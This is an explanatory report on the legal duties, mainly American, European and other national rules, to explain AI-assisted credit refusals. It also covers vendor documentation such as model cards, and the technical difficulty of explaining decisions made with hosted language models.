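For a few years, the CFPB's position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was that a lender had to give specific reasons even if its algorithm was too complex for it to identify them. A lender could not use such an algorithm if this left it unable to give accurate reasons, and its "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender had to be able to validate their accuracy, which might be impossible with less interpretable models.

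The sample notices attached to Regulation B include a CFPB checklist with entries such as "Unable to verify credit references". The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) states that a lender using AI can't just tick the nearest entry if its model relied on something more specific or something that isn't on the list.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave three reasons for the whole batch and no specific argument against either circular: it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back its enforcement, and companies have no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed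 both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026.

The legal duty is much the same without the circulars. The 2022 circular drew its conclusion from the regulation and commentary, which remain in force and have no exception for complicated models. The main rule in the 2023 circular also has a basis in the commentary on the sample forms, under which a lender does not satisfy the duty by ticking "the closest identifiable factor" if it actually used a different one. A lender could now argue for a more lenient reading without contradicting its regulator's published position, but it would still have to explain how a reason can "accurately describe" a factor that the lender cannot identify.

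Enforcement has changed more. The CFPB said in the withdrawal notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. A lender that sends vague notices is therefore less likely to face CFPB action than in 2022, but a state attorney general or another federal regulator may still act, and the applicant may still sue.

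In April 2026, the CFPB also amended Regulation B itself. The final rule, which took effect on 21 July, removed the "effects test", according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test for disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, without adequate business justification. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that strongly opposes the change, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the adverse action notice rules are among the parts left untouched.

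The amendment still affects what an applicant can do with the reasons. Suppose a model marks people down for "length of residence" and this mostly harms one ethnic group. Someone who discovers the pattern can no longer cite Regulation B to argue that the effect alone is unlawful. The revised commentary still allows claims that a neutral factor is a proxy for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied the factor intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. When a vendor chose the factors, most evidence of that intention will be in the vendor's files.

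According to NCLC, the Fair Housing Act remains a route for mortgages and state laws for other credit, and courts could reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington to have the rule set aside.

### Newer laws, and whether they require individual reasons

| Law | Applies from | What the person gets | Reasons for one decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
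| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notice that the technology is in use; after an adverse outcome, a plain-language explanation, access to data, correction and human review | Yes |
| California rules on automated decision-making technology | 1 January 2027 | Notice before use; information about the logic and outcome | Yes, on request |
| Australian Privacy Act amendments | 10 December 2026 | A description in the organisation's privacy policy | No |
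| South Korean AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Notice before use; an explanation where technically feasible | In principle |

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that helps make "consequential decisions" in areas such as education, employment and lending. It requires developers to supply documentation to deployers and gives new rights to the people affected.

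The deployer must tell people that it uses the technology. If the outcome is adverse, it must give the person a plain-language explanation within 30 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the person can then see and correct the personal data used in the decision and have an opportunity for meaningful human review. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a bank's duty, when it refuses a loan, to show the customer all the data that the AI used. The lender in the example could easily show the three values it sent, but if the vendor added its own data, the lender would need to get that from the vendor.

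Colorado goes further than Regulation B in helping applicants whose records are wrong. A federal notice might give "missed payments" as the reason. In Colorado, the applicant should also be able to see that the lender counted three missed payments, correct that number if it is wrong, and ask for a person to review the decision. The federal duty still applies alongside these rights, because Regulation B displaces only inconsistent state laws, and a state law that gives applicants more protection is not inconsistent with it.

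Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that a deployer uses to "materially influence" a decision. A score can do that even if a loan officer has the final say. One of the main questions for the state's attorney general, whose department had to write the detailed rules, was how much influence is "material". Ogletree, a law firm, reports that the attorney general also asked for views on how to divide responsibilities when a deployer relies on a vendor-operated tool.

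The first draft came out on 11 August. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it proposed standards for material influence, the contents of the explanation and "meaningful human review". After a revised draft in October and a public hearing, the department adopted its rules, as PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December. The rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, so they apply to decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications. They also set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

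Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, proposed a delay of at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw fairly objected that this promise doesn't bind the office later. The promise also means that an applicant who gets a poor explanation in January shouldn't expect the state to step in quickly.

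xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and Mills (2026) writes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended as a result. Deployers would be unwise to rely on that, because the suit began before the legislature replaced that law, and the attorney general's office has since adopted rules and explained how it means to enforce them.

### California

California's privacy regulator issued its rules under the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The requirements for automated decision-making technology take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business must notify people before it uses such technology for a significant decision, including one about lending, housing, jobs or healthcare. People can ask for an explanation and, in some cases, opt out.

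The California rules require an explanation specific to the individual. The business must give enough information about the logic for the person to understand how the technology processed their data to produce an output about them. It must also tell them the outcome and how it used the output to reach it. On paper, this is closer to the CJEU's standard than Regulation B is. One difference is that the California rules let a business withhold trade secrets without the case-by-case review by a court or authority that the CJEU requires.

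The right is narrower than it looks because the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A lending decision would probably fall outside the rules if a loan officer understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to overrule the score. Colorado's Act could still apply to that decision.

California's privacy law also exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy, and much of what credit agencies handle under the FCRA. These exemptions cover most of what a bank collects from a personal loan applicant. A refused borrower in California will therefore usually have to rely on the federal notice, even though the state lists lending as a significant decision. A rejected job applicant has more to gain from the new rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's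 *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's Act covers various data sets that California exempts.

### Australia and South Korea

Australia's 2024 amendments to its Privacy Act create a new duty that starts on 10 December 2026. It applies when an organisation uses personal information in a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A credit score bought from a vendor could meet that test even if an employee makes the final decision.

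However, the organisation only has to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information the program uses, what kinds of decisions it makes alone and what kinds it contributes to. A lender could write this without knowing how the vendor's model works. Someone refused a loan could find out that the lender uses software to assess applications, but this duty would not entitle them to learn why the lender refused theirs.

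South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and treats loan screening as a "high-impact" use of AI. Companies that provide high-impact AI must notify users in advance and have a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to develop the system. The Act separately recognises that people affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria.

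Both provisions on explanation apply only as far as an explanation is technically possible. A company with an opaque model could therefore argue that it can't explain more, an argument the CFPB rejected in its 2022 circular. The advance notice may also not reach the applicant, because it goes to the "user" of the AI service, and when a bank buys scores from a vendor, the user could be the bank.

Someone refused a loan in South Korea would do better to rely on older, more specific laws. The Credit Information Act lets people ask for the result of an automated credit assessment, its main criteria and an outline of the information used. They can then submit information in their favour, or have errors corrected and the assessment run again. Since March 2024, the country's data protection law has also let people request an explanation of fully automated decisions in other fields.

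## What must a vendor disclose, and do model cards supply it?

A lender that must explain a decision to an applicant depends on its vendor for much of the content, but the laws requiring the explanation mostly don't specify how the lender should get it. Separate rules require vendors to hand over documents, starting on 1 January 2027 in Colorado and on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the EU. The documents include the model's purpose, accuracy and known limits, but they don't have to state why the model gave a particular applicant a low score.

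### Documents under the AI Act

The AI Act requires five kinds of document that could be relevant to the refused loan. Only the instructions for use go specifically to the lender.

| Document | Who supplies it | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | The vendor | Authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The vendor | The lender, as deployer | 2 December 2027 |
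| Supplier agreement (Article 25(4)) | The vendor and its own suppliers | The vendor | 2 December 2027 |
| Information about a general-purpose model (Article 53, Annex XII) | The model's maker | The vendor, if it builds on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | The general-purpose model's maker | The public | 2 August 2025 |

The National Law Review confirms that the 2027 date covers credit assessment. Vendors of systems already in use by then may be exempt until the design changes significantly, so some lenders could wait longer for instructions from vendors. Makers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

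The technical documentation would probably help the lender most. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise and the relevance of its different parameters. For a credit model, this could show how much missed payments usually count, which is close to the "logic" that the lender must explain. But the document's purpose, according to Taylor Wessing, is to show that the system complies with the Act. The vendor writes it for regulators, and Article 11 gives deployers no right to see it, so a lender that wants a copy has to negotiate for one.

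The European Commission's *Article 13*, an official online version of the amended text, lists what the instructions for use must contain. The vendor must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or put people's rights at risk. The instructions must also cover human oversight, maintenance, updates and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups. A lender might learn from the group results that the model is less accurate for people with short credit histories, and send those applications to a loan officer.

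Two items on the list come closer to an explanation. The vendor must, "where applicable", describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and give deployers information that helps them interpret the output. A vendor whose product has no explanation function could argue that the first item doesn't apply to it. The lender could reply that Article 13 also requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and that a bare score doesn't meet this requirement.

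The lender has the better argument when a score decides who gets a loan, but "interpreting" a score might only mean knowing what risk of default it stands for. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the Act treats explainability as essential but prescribes no technique for it. Until standards or court rulings fill that gap, vendors have considerable room to choose what they provide.

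### What the vendor can demand from its own suppliers

A vendor may need information from other companies before it can answer the lender. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

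The lender isn't a party to this agreement. Schnurr (2026) argues in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a supplier may decline any request for information the vendor doesn't need to meet a specific obligation under the AI Act. If he is right, the vendor can't use Article 25(4) to get information merely because the lender must answer an applicant under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

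Vendors also face a practical problem when they access a language model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's maker. Schnurr suggests that each company collect information from its direct suppliers and pass it on, which would be easier than having the vendor find every company in the chain. But he acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely leaves open what those earlier companies owe each other.

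The European Commission's *Article 53* separately requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that intend to build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters and licence. Where applicable, the maker must also describe the type and origin of the training data. A vendor could use this information to decide whether the model suits its product, but nothing on the list concerns an individual output.

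### When the lender becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a lender can take on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. For example, a lender that set up a general-purpose AI assistant to rate applicants' creditworthiness would probably become the provider. It would then have to write the system's technical documentation without being able to inspect the underlying model.

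In return, the original provider must cooperate. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, this includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. An ordinary deployer is entitled to less. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and trade secrets remain protected either way. A lender that ignores such a restriction could take on the provider's obligations without any right to the original provider's help in meeting them.

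### An older duty under the GDPR

The GDPR may help lenders in the EU sooner. If the vendor processes applicants' data only on the lender's behalf, Article 28 says their contract must require the vendor to help the lender respond when people exercise their data protection rights. Those rights include access to information about the logic of an automated decision. The lender can therefore ask the vendor for help with one applicant's request without waiting until December 2027.

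The vendor has to help only "insofar as this is possible", which leaves room to dispute what is possible when the model is opaque. The lender also can't rely on Article 28 if the vendor is itself a controller, as SCHUFA was.

### Colorado and American banks

Colorado's new law requires developers to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, the types of data used to train it, its known risks and limitations, and any updates, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Notice of updates is particularly useful to customers of hosted models. The "types of data" may reveal little, since a vendor could write "loan repayment records" without saying whose records or from which years.

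A lender that receives a poor document can't sue under the Colorado law, because the law gives no private right of action. The state must also give most companies 60 days to fix a violation. The lender may therefore get better information faster through its contract.

American banks long relied on 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, to decide how to check vendors' models. Three federal regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). They also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Vendor contracts or policies that still cite SR 11-7 are out of date.

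The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a proprietary model. It says it is still sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to compare the model's results with what later happened. The 2011 guidance was firmer, stating that banks should require vendors to provide evidence explaining a product's components, design and intended use.

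The new guidance gives a bank little leverage over its vendor. The regulators state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers conventional credit models but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that reads bank statements, even though a bank is likely to need more help understanding the language model.

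### Britain leaves much of it to contracts

The UK has a version of the GDPR's rule on assistance but no general law that makes AI vendors document their products for deployers. A British lender's access to information therefore depends heavily on its contract with the vendor. A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, also expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability for AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce thinks makers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they couldn't foresee.

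*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, found that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. It noted that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and aren't in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm.

If the vendor's standard terms make the lender responsible for any unlawful refusal, the vendor has less reason to investigate its own model or share what it knows. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends a new AI law with mandatory transparency and a duty of due diligence at every stage of the supply chain. The government may reject these recommendations.

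Morrison Foerster reports that a contract in Colorado can't indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of the technology, and that developer and deployer can both be liable in proportion to their responsibility. A Colorado vendor therefore has a stronger reason than a British one to find out whether its model discriminates.

### What goes into a model card

Much of the general information that deployers need could fit in a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google at the time, proposed the format in 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a short document describing its purpose and how well it worked for different groups of people.

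"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections. A credit-scoring vendor would begin with details such as the model's developer, version and date. Under intended use, it might list personal loans but exclude mortgages. The "factors" section names groups and conditions that could affect performance, such as applicants with short credit histories. Under metrics, the vendor explains how it measured accuracy and which cut-off it assumed. It then describes the data used for testing and for training, and reports the results for each group and for combinations of groups. The last two sections cover ethical considerations, such as the use of sensitive data, and caveats and recommendations.

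A good model card differs from a sales brochure mainly in that it reports results by group. A model might wrongly give low scores to 5% of reliable borrowers overall but to 15% of those under 25. A lender that saw only the overall figure would have no reason to check how the model treats younger applicants.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a companion document for data, the datasheet. Its questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, suitable uses, distribution and maintainer. For a credit model, a datasheet could show that the data include only people who got loans. Nobody knows whether the applicants refused at the time would have repaid, so the model may be less reliable for people like them.

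IBM researchers proposed the FactSheet, modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. It describes a complete AI service, which may combine several models, and covers the service's performance, safety, security and the origin of its components. A FactSheet suits a hosted product better than a model card does, because the lender buys the whole service.

AI laboratories have since adopted system cards, which also describe a whole product and its safeguards. System cards are often much longer than Mitchell's template, and much of their content covers dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour.

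### Testing the cards against the refused loan

Suppose the vendor adds OpenAI's o3 to its product to read applicants' bank statements. OpenAI has since released newer models, but o3's April 2025 system card can be compared with outside researchers' assessment of what OpenAI disclosed about the model.

The card names broad sources of training data, including public internet material and data from partners and users. It reports tests of harmful requests, attempts to bypass safeguards, factual errors and social stereotypes. OpenAI also had outside organisations test the model and assessed whether it could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. All this is relevant to deciding whether to release o3 to the public, but little of it concerns lending.

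| Question about the refused loan | A complete model card for the vendor's credit model | OpenAI's system card for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model suit loan decisions? | Yes, under intended use | No results on lending |
| Does it work less well for some groups? | Yes, as averages | Only general tests of bias |
| What kinds of data did the maker train it on? | Yes | In broad terms |
| Which of this applicant's data did it use? | No | No |
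| What lowered this applicant's score the most? | No | No |
| What change would have led to approval? | No | No |

The CJEU's standard and Regulation B concern the applicant's own data and the main reasons for the refusal, and neither card supplies those. The o3 card is little help even with the lender's more general questions. In one test, o3 gave false information in response to 33% of questions about people. That result is a good reason not to rely on o3's memory for facts about an applicant, but it doesn't show whether o3 misread this applicant's bank statement.

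### How much do companies disclose?

Many cards fall well short of Mitchell's template. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A deployer needs the information on limitations and evaluation to judge whether a model is suitable.

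Liang's team also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with more downloads. Developers may therefore benefit from better documentation. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It also covered only downloadable models, so it doesn't show how well vendors document closed models for paying customers.

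According to Verma and colleagues, documentation is often poor because developers work on several projects at once and tend to see it as slow and optional, and because the requirements are less clear and less strictly enforced than in fields such as healthcare. Their account suggests that a better template won't help much unless customers or regulators insist on it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on large AI companies. It scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their leading models, what the models are like, and how people use them. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the rest from public information, using AI agents to help find material. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

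The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the best-known companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

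The findings on testing matter more to a lender than the overall average. Companies reported many evaluations, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. If a model's training data included the test questions, its scores may overstate how well it will handle new cases.

Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Annex XII requires model makers to give some of these facts to companies that build on their models. A vendor in the EU may therefore be able to get information that isn't on the public card, and a lender should ask what the vendor has received.

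Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than those serving consumers, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. Perhaps business customers demand more information, but the index can't establish the cause. The index covers makers of general-purpose models, not specialist credit-scoring companies, whose documents could be better or worse.

### Why a complete card can't explain a refusal

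Suppose a vendor has two credit models. One rejects anyone with three or more missed payments, and the other rejects anyone whose debts exceed 45% of their income. Both predict repayment correctly for 90% of borrowers in every group the vendor tested, so their model cards could report identical results.

Suppose the applicant has three missed payments and debts of 50% of income. Both models reject the application, but for different reasons. The applicant should dispute or wait out the missed payments if the lender uses the first model, but pay down debt if it uses the second. The lender can't work out which advice to give from the performance figures, however many groups and tests the vendor adds.

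Knowing which inputs matter most on average would help, but it wouldn't explain an individual decision. Missed payments might be the most important factor across all applicants, yet someone who has never missed one could be refused because of their debts. A lender that copied the general ranking into an adverse action notice would give that person a false reason.

Only a document that contains the whole rule in readable form, like SCHUFA's published table of points, can explain individual decisions.

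The claims in a model card may also be wrong, because the vendor usually writes the card, chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. The Transparency Index doesn't remove this problem, because it scores companies on whether they disclose enough information without establishing that the information is true. The AI Act won't fully remove it for credit scoring either, since vendors will generally assess their own compliance without an outside body. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

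A lender can check some of a vendor's claims by comparing scores with later repayments, and an outside auditor may be able to check more. Until someone has checked the accuracy figures on a model card, the lender should treat them as the vendor's own claims.

### The vendors' case for disclosing less

Vendors have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. According to Schnurr, source code, model weights and internal documentation may contain trade secrets. Performance results can also be commercially sensitive, since competitors could use them. Details of a security weakness could help someone attack the system.

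Broad or speculative requests could also take up a supplier's staff time and delay answers to more important ones, especially if the supplier has thousands of customers. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if their obligations are uncertain or excessive, which could deprive people of useful products in fields such as medicine. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from narrower duties, although he wrote it in a personal capacity.

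These arguments are stronger against publication than against disclosure to a customer. Schnurr himself proposes sorting information by sensitivity. A vendor could publish the model's purpose and main functions, share test results with the lender under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. This would protect many secrets, but the lender would still lack whatever the third party couldn't pass on. An applicant also can't do much with an assurance that somebody else has seen the evidence.

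The cost argument also depends on what the lender asks for. Answering each customer's questions by hand is expensive, but a vendor can write one good set of instructions for all of them. It may also be able to generate reasons automatically with each score. American lenders already have to disclose the key factors behind the credit scores they use, so sellers of conventional scores can't easily claim that supplying individual reasons is impractical.

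## Why is a hosted model hard to explain?

A lender that uses a hosted model sees the data it sends and the result that comes back. In between, the vendor can add data, choose among several models and block or alter the result, often without the lender knowing. Repeating the calculation later may not help explain the result, because the vendor may have replaced the model.

How serious these problems are depends on what the lender has bought:

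- It can train its own credit model on a cloud platform such as Google Cloud or Amazon Web Services (AWS), which supplies the computers and software.
- It can buy a ready-made score from a company that built the model and chose the data.
- It can send text to a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which the maker did not design specifically for lending.

A model that the lender trained itself is by far the easiest to explain.

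### The path of one application

Suppose the vendor in the loan example uses a language model to read bank statements and a separate model to calculate the score. The application then goes through six steps.

| Step | What the lender can record | What the lender can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The lender prepares the data | The original documents, the values it sends and its rules for filling gaps | Nothing, if it keeps good records |
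| The vendor processes the data | Whatever the vendor documents | The vendor's instructions to the language model, any data it adds, and how it converts the values |
| The vendor's software picks a model | The model's name, if the vendor returns it | Why it picked that model |
| The model calculates a result | The time of the request | The weights and intermediate values |
| Filters check the result | Any error or refusal message | The filters' rules and any result they held back |
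| The vendor returns the score | The score and any reasons supplied with it | Any digits the vendor rounded off |

Mistakes can begin with the lender. If its software replaces a missing income figure with zero, the vendor's model will score the applicant as having no income. The lender can trace the error only if it kept both the original application and the values it sent. Jankov and Piernot note that companies' logs often omit the instructions to the model, any documents the software retrieved for it, and later processing of the result.

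A model's name may not identify the model that processed an application. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, explains that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". A credit score vendor could similarly sell a single product that uses one model for people with long credit histories and another for everyone else.

OpenAI also runs automatic checks on the output of its GPT-5.6 models for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. These checks can pause or block a response, and OpenAI acknowledges that they occasionally affect legitimate work. A bank statement is unlikely to trigger them. But if one did, and the vendor's software treated the blocked response as a missing document, the lender could refuse the applicant for a reason unrelated to their finances.

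Many language models generate reasoning text before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that customers can't see this text through the company's interface, although they pay for it. In some cases OpenAI returns an encrypted copy, which customers can't read but can store and send back with a later request. Even if customers could read the reasoning, they couldn't be sure why the model gave its answer, because a model's stated reasons can be unreliable.

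### No weights, gradients or training data

Without the weights, the lender can't calculate gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. This rules out explanation methods such as integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the applicant's data.

The lender can still calculate attributions by changing the inputs and observing the score. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes a sampling method that works this way but takes more computation than necessary for models with usable gradients. The lender can't use gradient-based methods, which need less computation, or see the model's internal workings.

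Without training data, it is harder to choose a sound reference case. Suppose a model deducts 20 points for each missed payment and 2 points for each percentage point of the applicant's debt ratio. The applicant has three missed payments and a debt ratio of 50%.

Compared with a borrower who has no missed payments and a debt ratio of 40%, the applicant loses 60 points for missed payments and 20 for debt. Compared with a borrower who has two missed payments and a debt ratio of 30%, the applicant loses 20 points for missed payments and 40 for debt. Both calculations are correct, but the main reason for the low score is missed payments in the first and debt in the second. Google Cloud warns that attributions can change significantly with the reference case.

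The lender could use its own past applicants as the reference. This may be sensible, but the lender can't check how those applicants differ from the borrowers in the vendor's data.

Without the training data, the lender also can't explain a decision by showing similar cases from it. Google's tool can find such cases for some neural networks by comparing the network's internal representations, so it requires access to both the model and the data.

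### Rounded scores and missing probabilities

Rounding scores can hide the effect of an input. Suppose a model calculates a score of 586, and a lower debt ratio would raise it to 594. If the vendor rounds to the nearest ten, the lender gets 590 both times and may wrongly conclude that debt made no difference. Rounding does less harm to counterfactual explanations, since the lender only needs to know whether the changed application passes the cut-off.

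For language models, the equivalent loss is that the lender can't see the model's probabilities. These models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a probability for each possible next token. If a model classifies a payment as rent, the probabilities could show whether "loan repayment" was almost as likely. The lender could then send uncertain cases to a loan officer.

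OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes an option to return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But the GPT-6 models don't support this option while reasoning is on, and customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer who lost token probabilities when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked for another way to measure confidence.

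The lender can estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but it has to pay for each attempt.

### Different answers to the same request

A language model can give different answers to identical requests because the software usually picks among likely tokens partly at random. Developers have traditionally been able to reduce this variation with a setting called temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the version of the company's interface dated 21 October 2026, and OpenAI doesn't support it for GPT-6 models when reasoning is on.

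OpenAI also has a "seed" setting that makes repeated requests more likely to return the same result, but it has never guaranteed identical answers. OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated, which means it plans to withdraw the setting or no longer recommends using it.

Random variation makes it harder to test what affected a decision. Suppose the lender removes the three missed payments from the application, and the score rises by 15 points. If scores for identical applications vary by 20 points, the rise could be due to chance. The lender would have to submit both versions many times and compare the averages. It would then know how missed payments usually affect the score, but it couldn't be sure how much they contributed on the day of the refusal.

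Conventional credit models mostly avoid this problem, because the same inputs normally produce the same score until the vendor changes the model.

### When the model has changed or gone

OpenAI will shut down o3, the model in the earlier bank-statement example, on 11 December 2026, according to its list of deprecated models. Several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and says it has deprecated most models around a year after release.

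These periods can be shorter than the time an applicant has to ask for reasons. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Suppose an American lender used that model to assess an application and sent a refusal on 15 October that offered reasons on request. Under Regulation B, the applicant could ask for them until 14 December, two weeks after the model was due to retire.

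By then, any request to the model would fail. The lender could run the application through a newer model, but the result wouldn't show how the old one reached its answer. Court disputes can last much longer, and the SCHUFA claimant waited five years.

The retired model may still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. A vendor could therefore have what is needed to repeat a decision even though the lender cannot.

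Announcements may also fail to reach the lender. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who actively use a model, so here the email goes to the score vendor. Claude's retirement dates can differ on services that Amazon and Google operate themselves. The tracker *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for standard GPT-4o deployments on its cloud from 9 March 2026. A company that missed the announcement could have kept making decisions without knowing that the model had changed.

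Recording a model's name may not be enough to identify what produced a past decision, because a model's behaviour can change under the same name, as Facchini found. OpenAI provides a code called the system fingerprint, which customers can use to monitor changes in the systems running a model, but the code doesn't show how a change affected anyone's result. Statistical tests can also help detect a changed model, but they can't restore the old one.

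### Query costs and restrictions on testing

The Shapley value, from game theory, is the standard way to divide credit among inputs. It averages the effect of adding an input to every possible combination of the others. Three inputs have eight combinations, but 50 have more than a quadrillion. AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* calls the full calculation impractical at that size, so explanation tools estimate the result from fewer queries.

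Even the estimate can be expensive with a language model. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5. If a bank statement takes 10,000 tokens and the model's response takes 1,000, each query costs 15 cents. Testing 1,000 altered versions of the statement would cost $150 for one applicant, and repeating each test ten times to average out random variation would bring the total to $1,500. A cheaper model or discounts for repeated text would reduce the bill, but a lender could hardly justify the expense for every small loan.

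With some ready-made scores, the lender can't test how changes in an applicant's record would affect the score. A credit agency may need only the applicant's identity, because it looks up missed payments in its own records. The lender then can't request a score for the same person with a clean record, so attributions and counterfactuals would have to come from the agency.

Contracts can forbid tests that are technically possible. Software licences often prohibit reverse engineering, and a vendor might argue that submitting thousands of altered applications is an attempt to copy its model. The argument would be stronger if the lender used the scores to train an imitation of the model, which is one way to explain a closed model. Whether the vendor is right depends on the contract's wording, so a lender should check it before testing.

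### Models the lender trains itself

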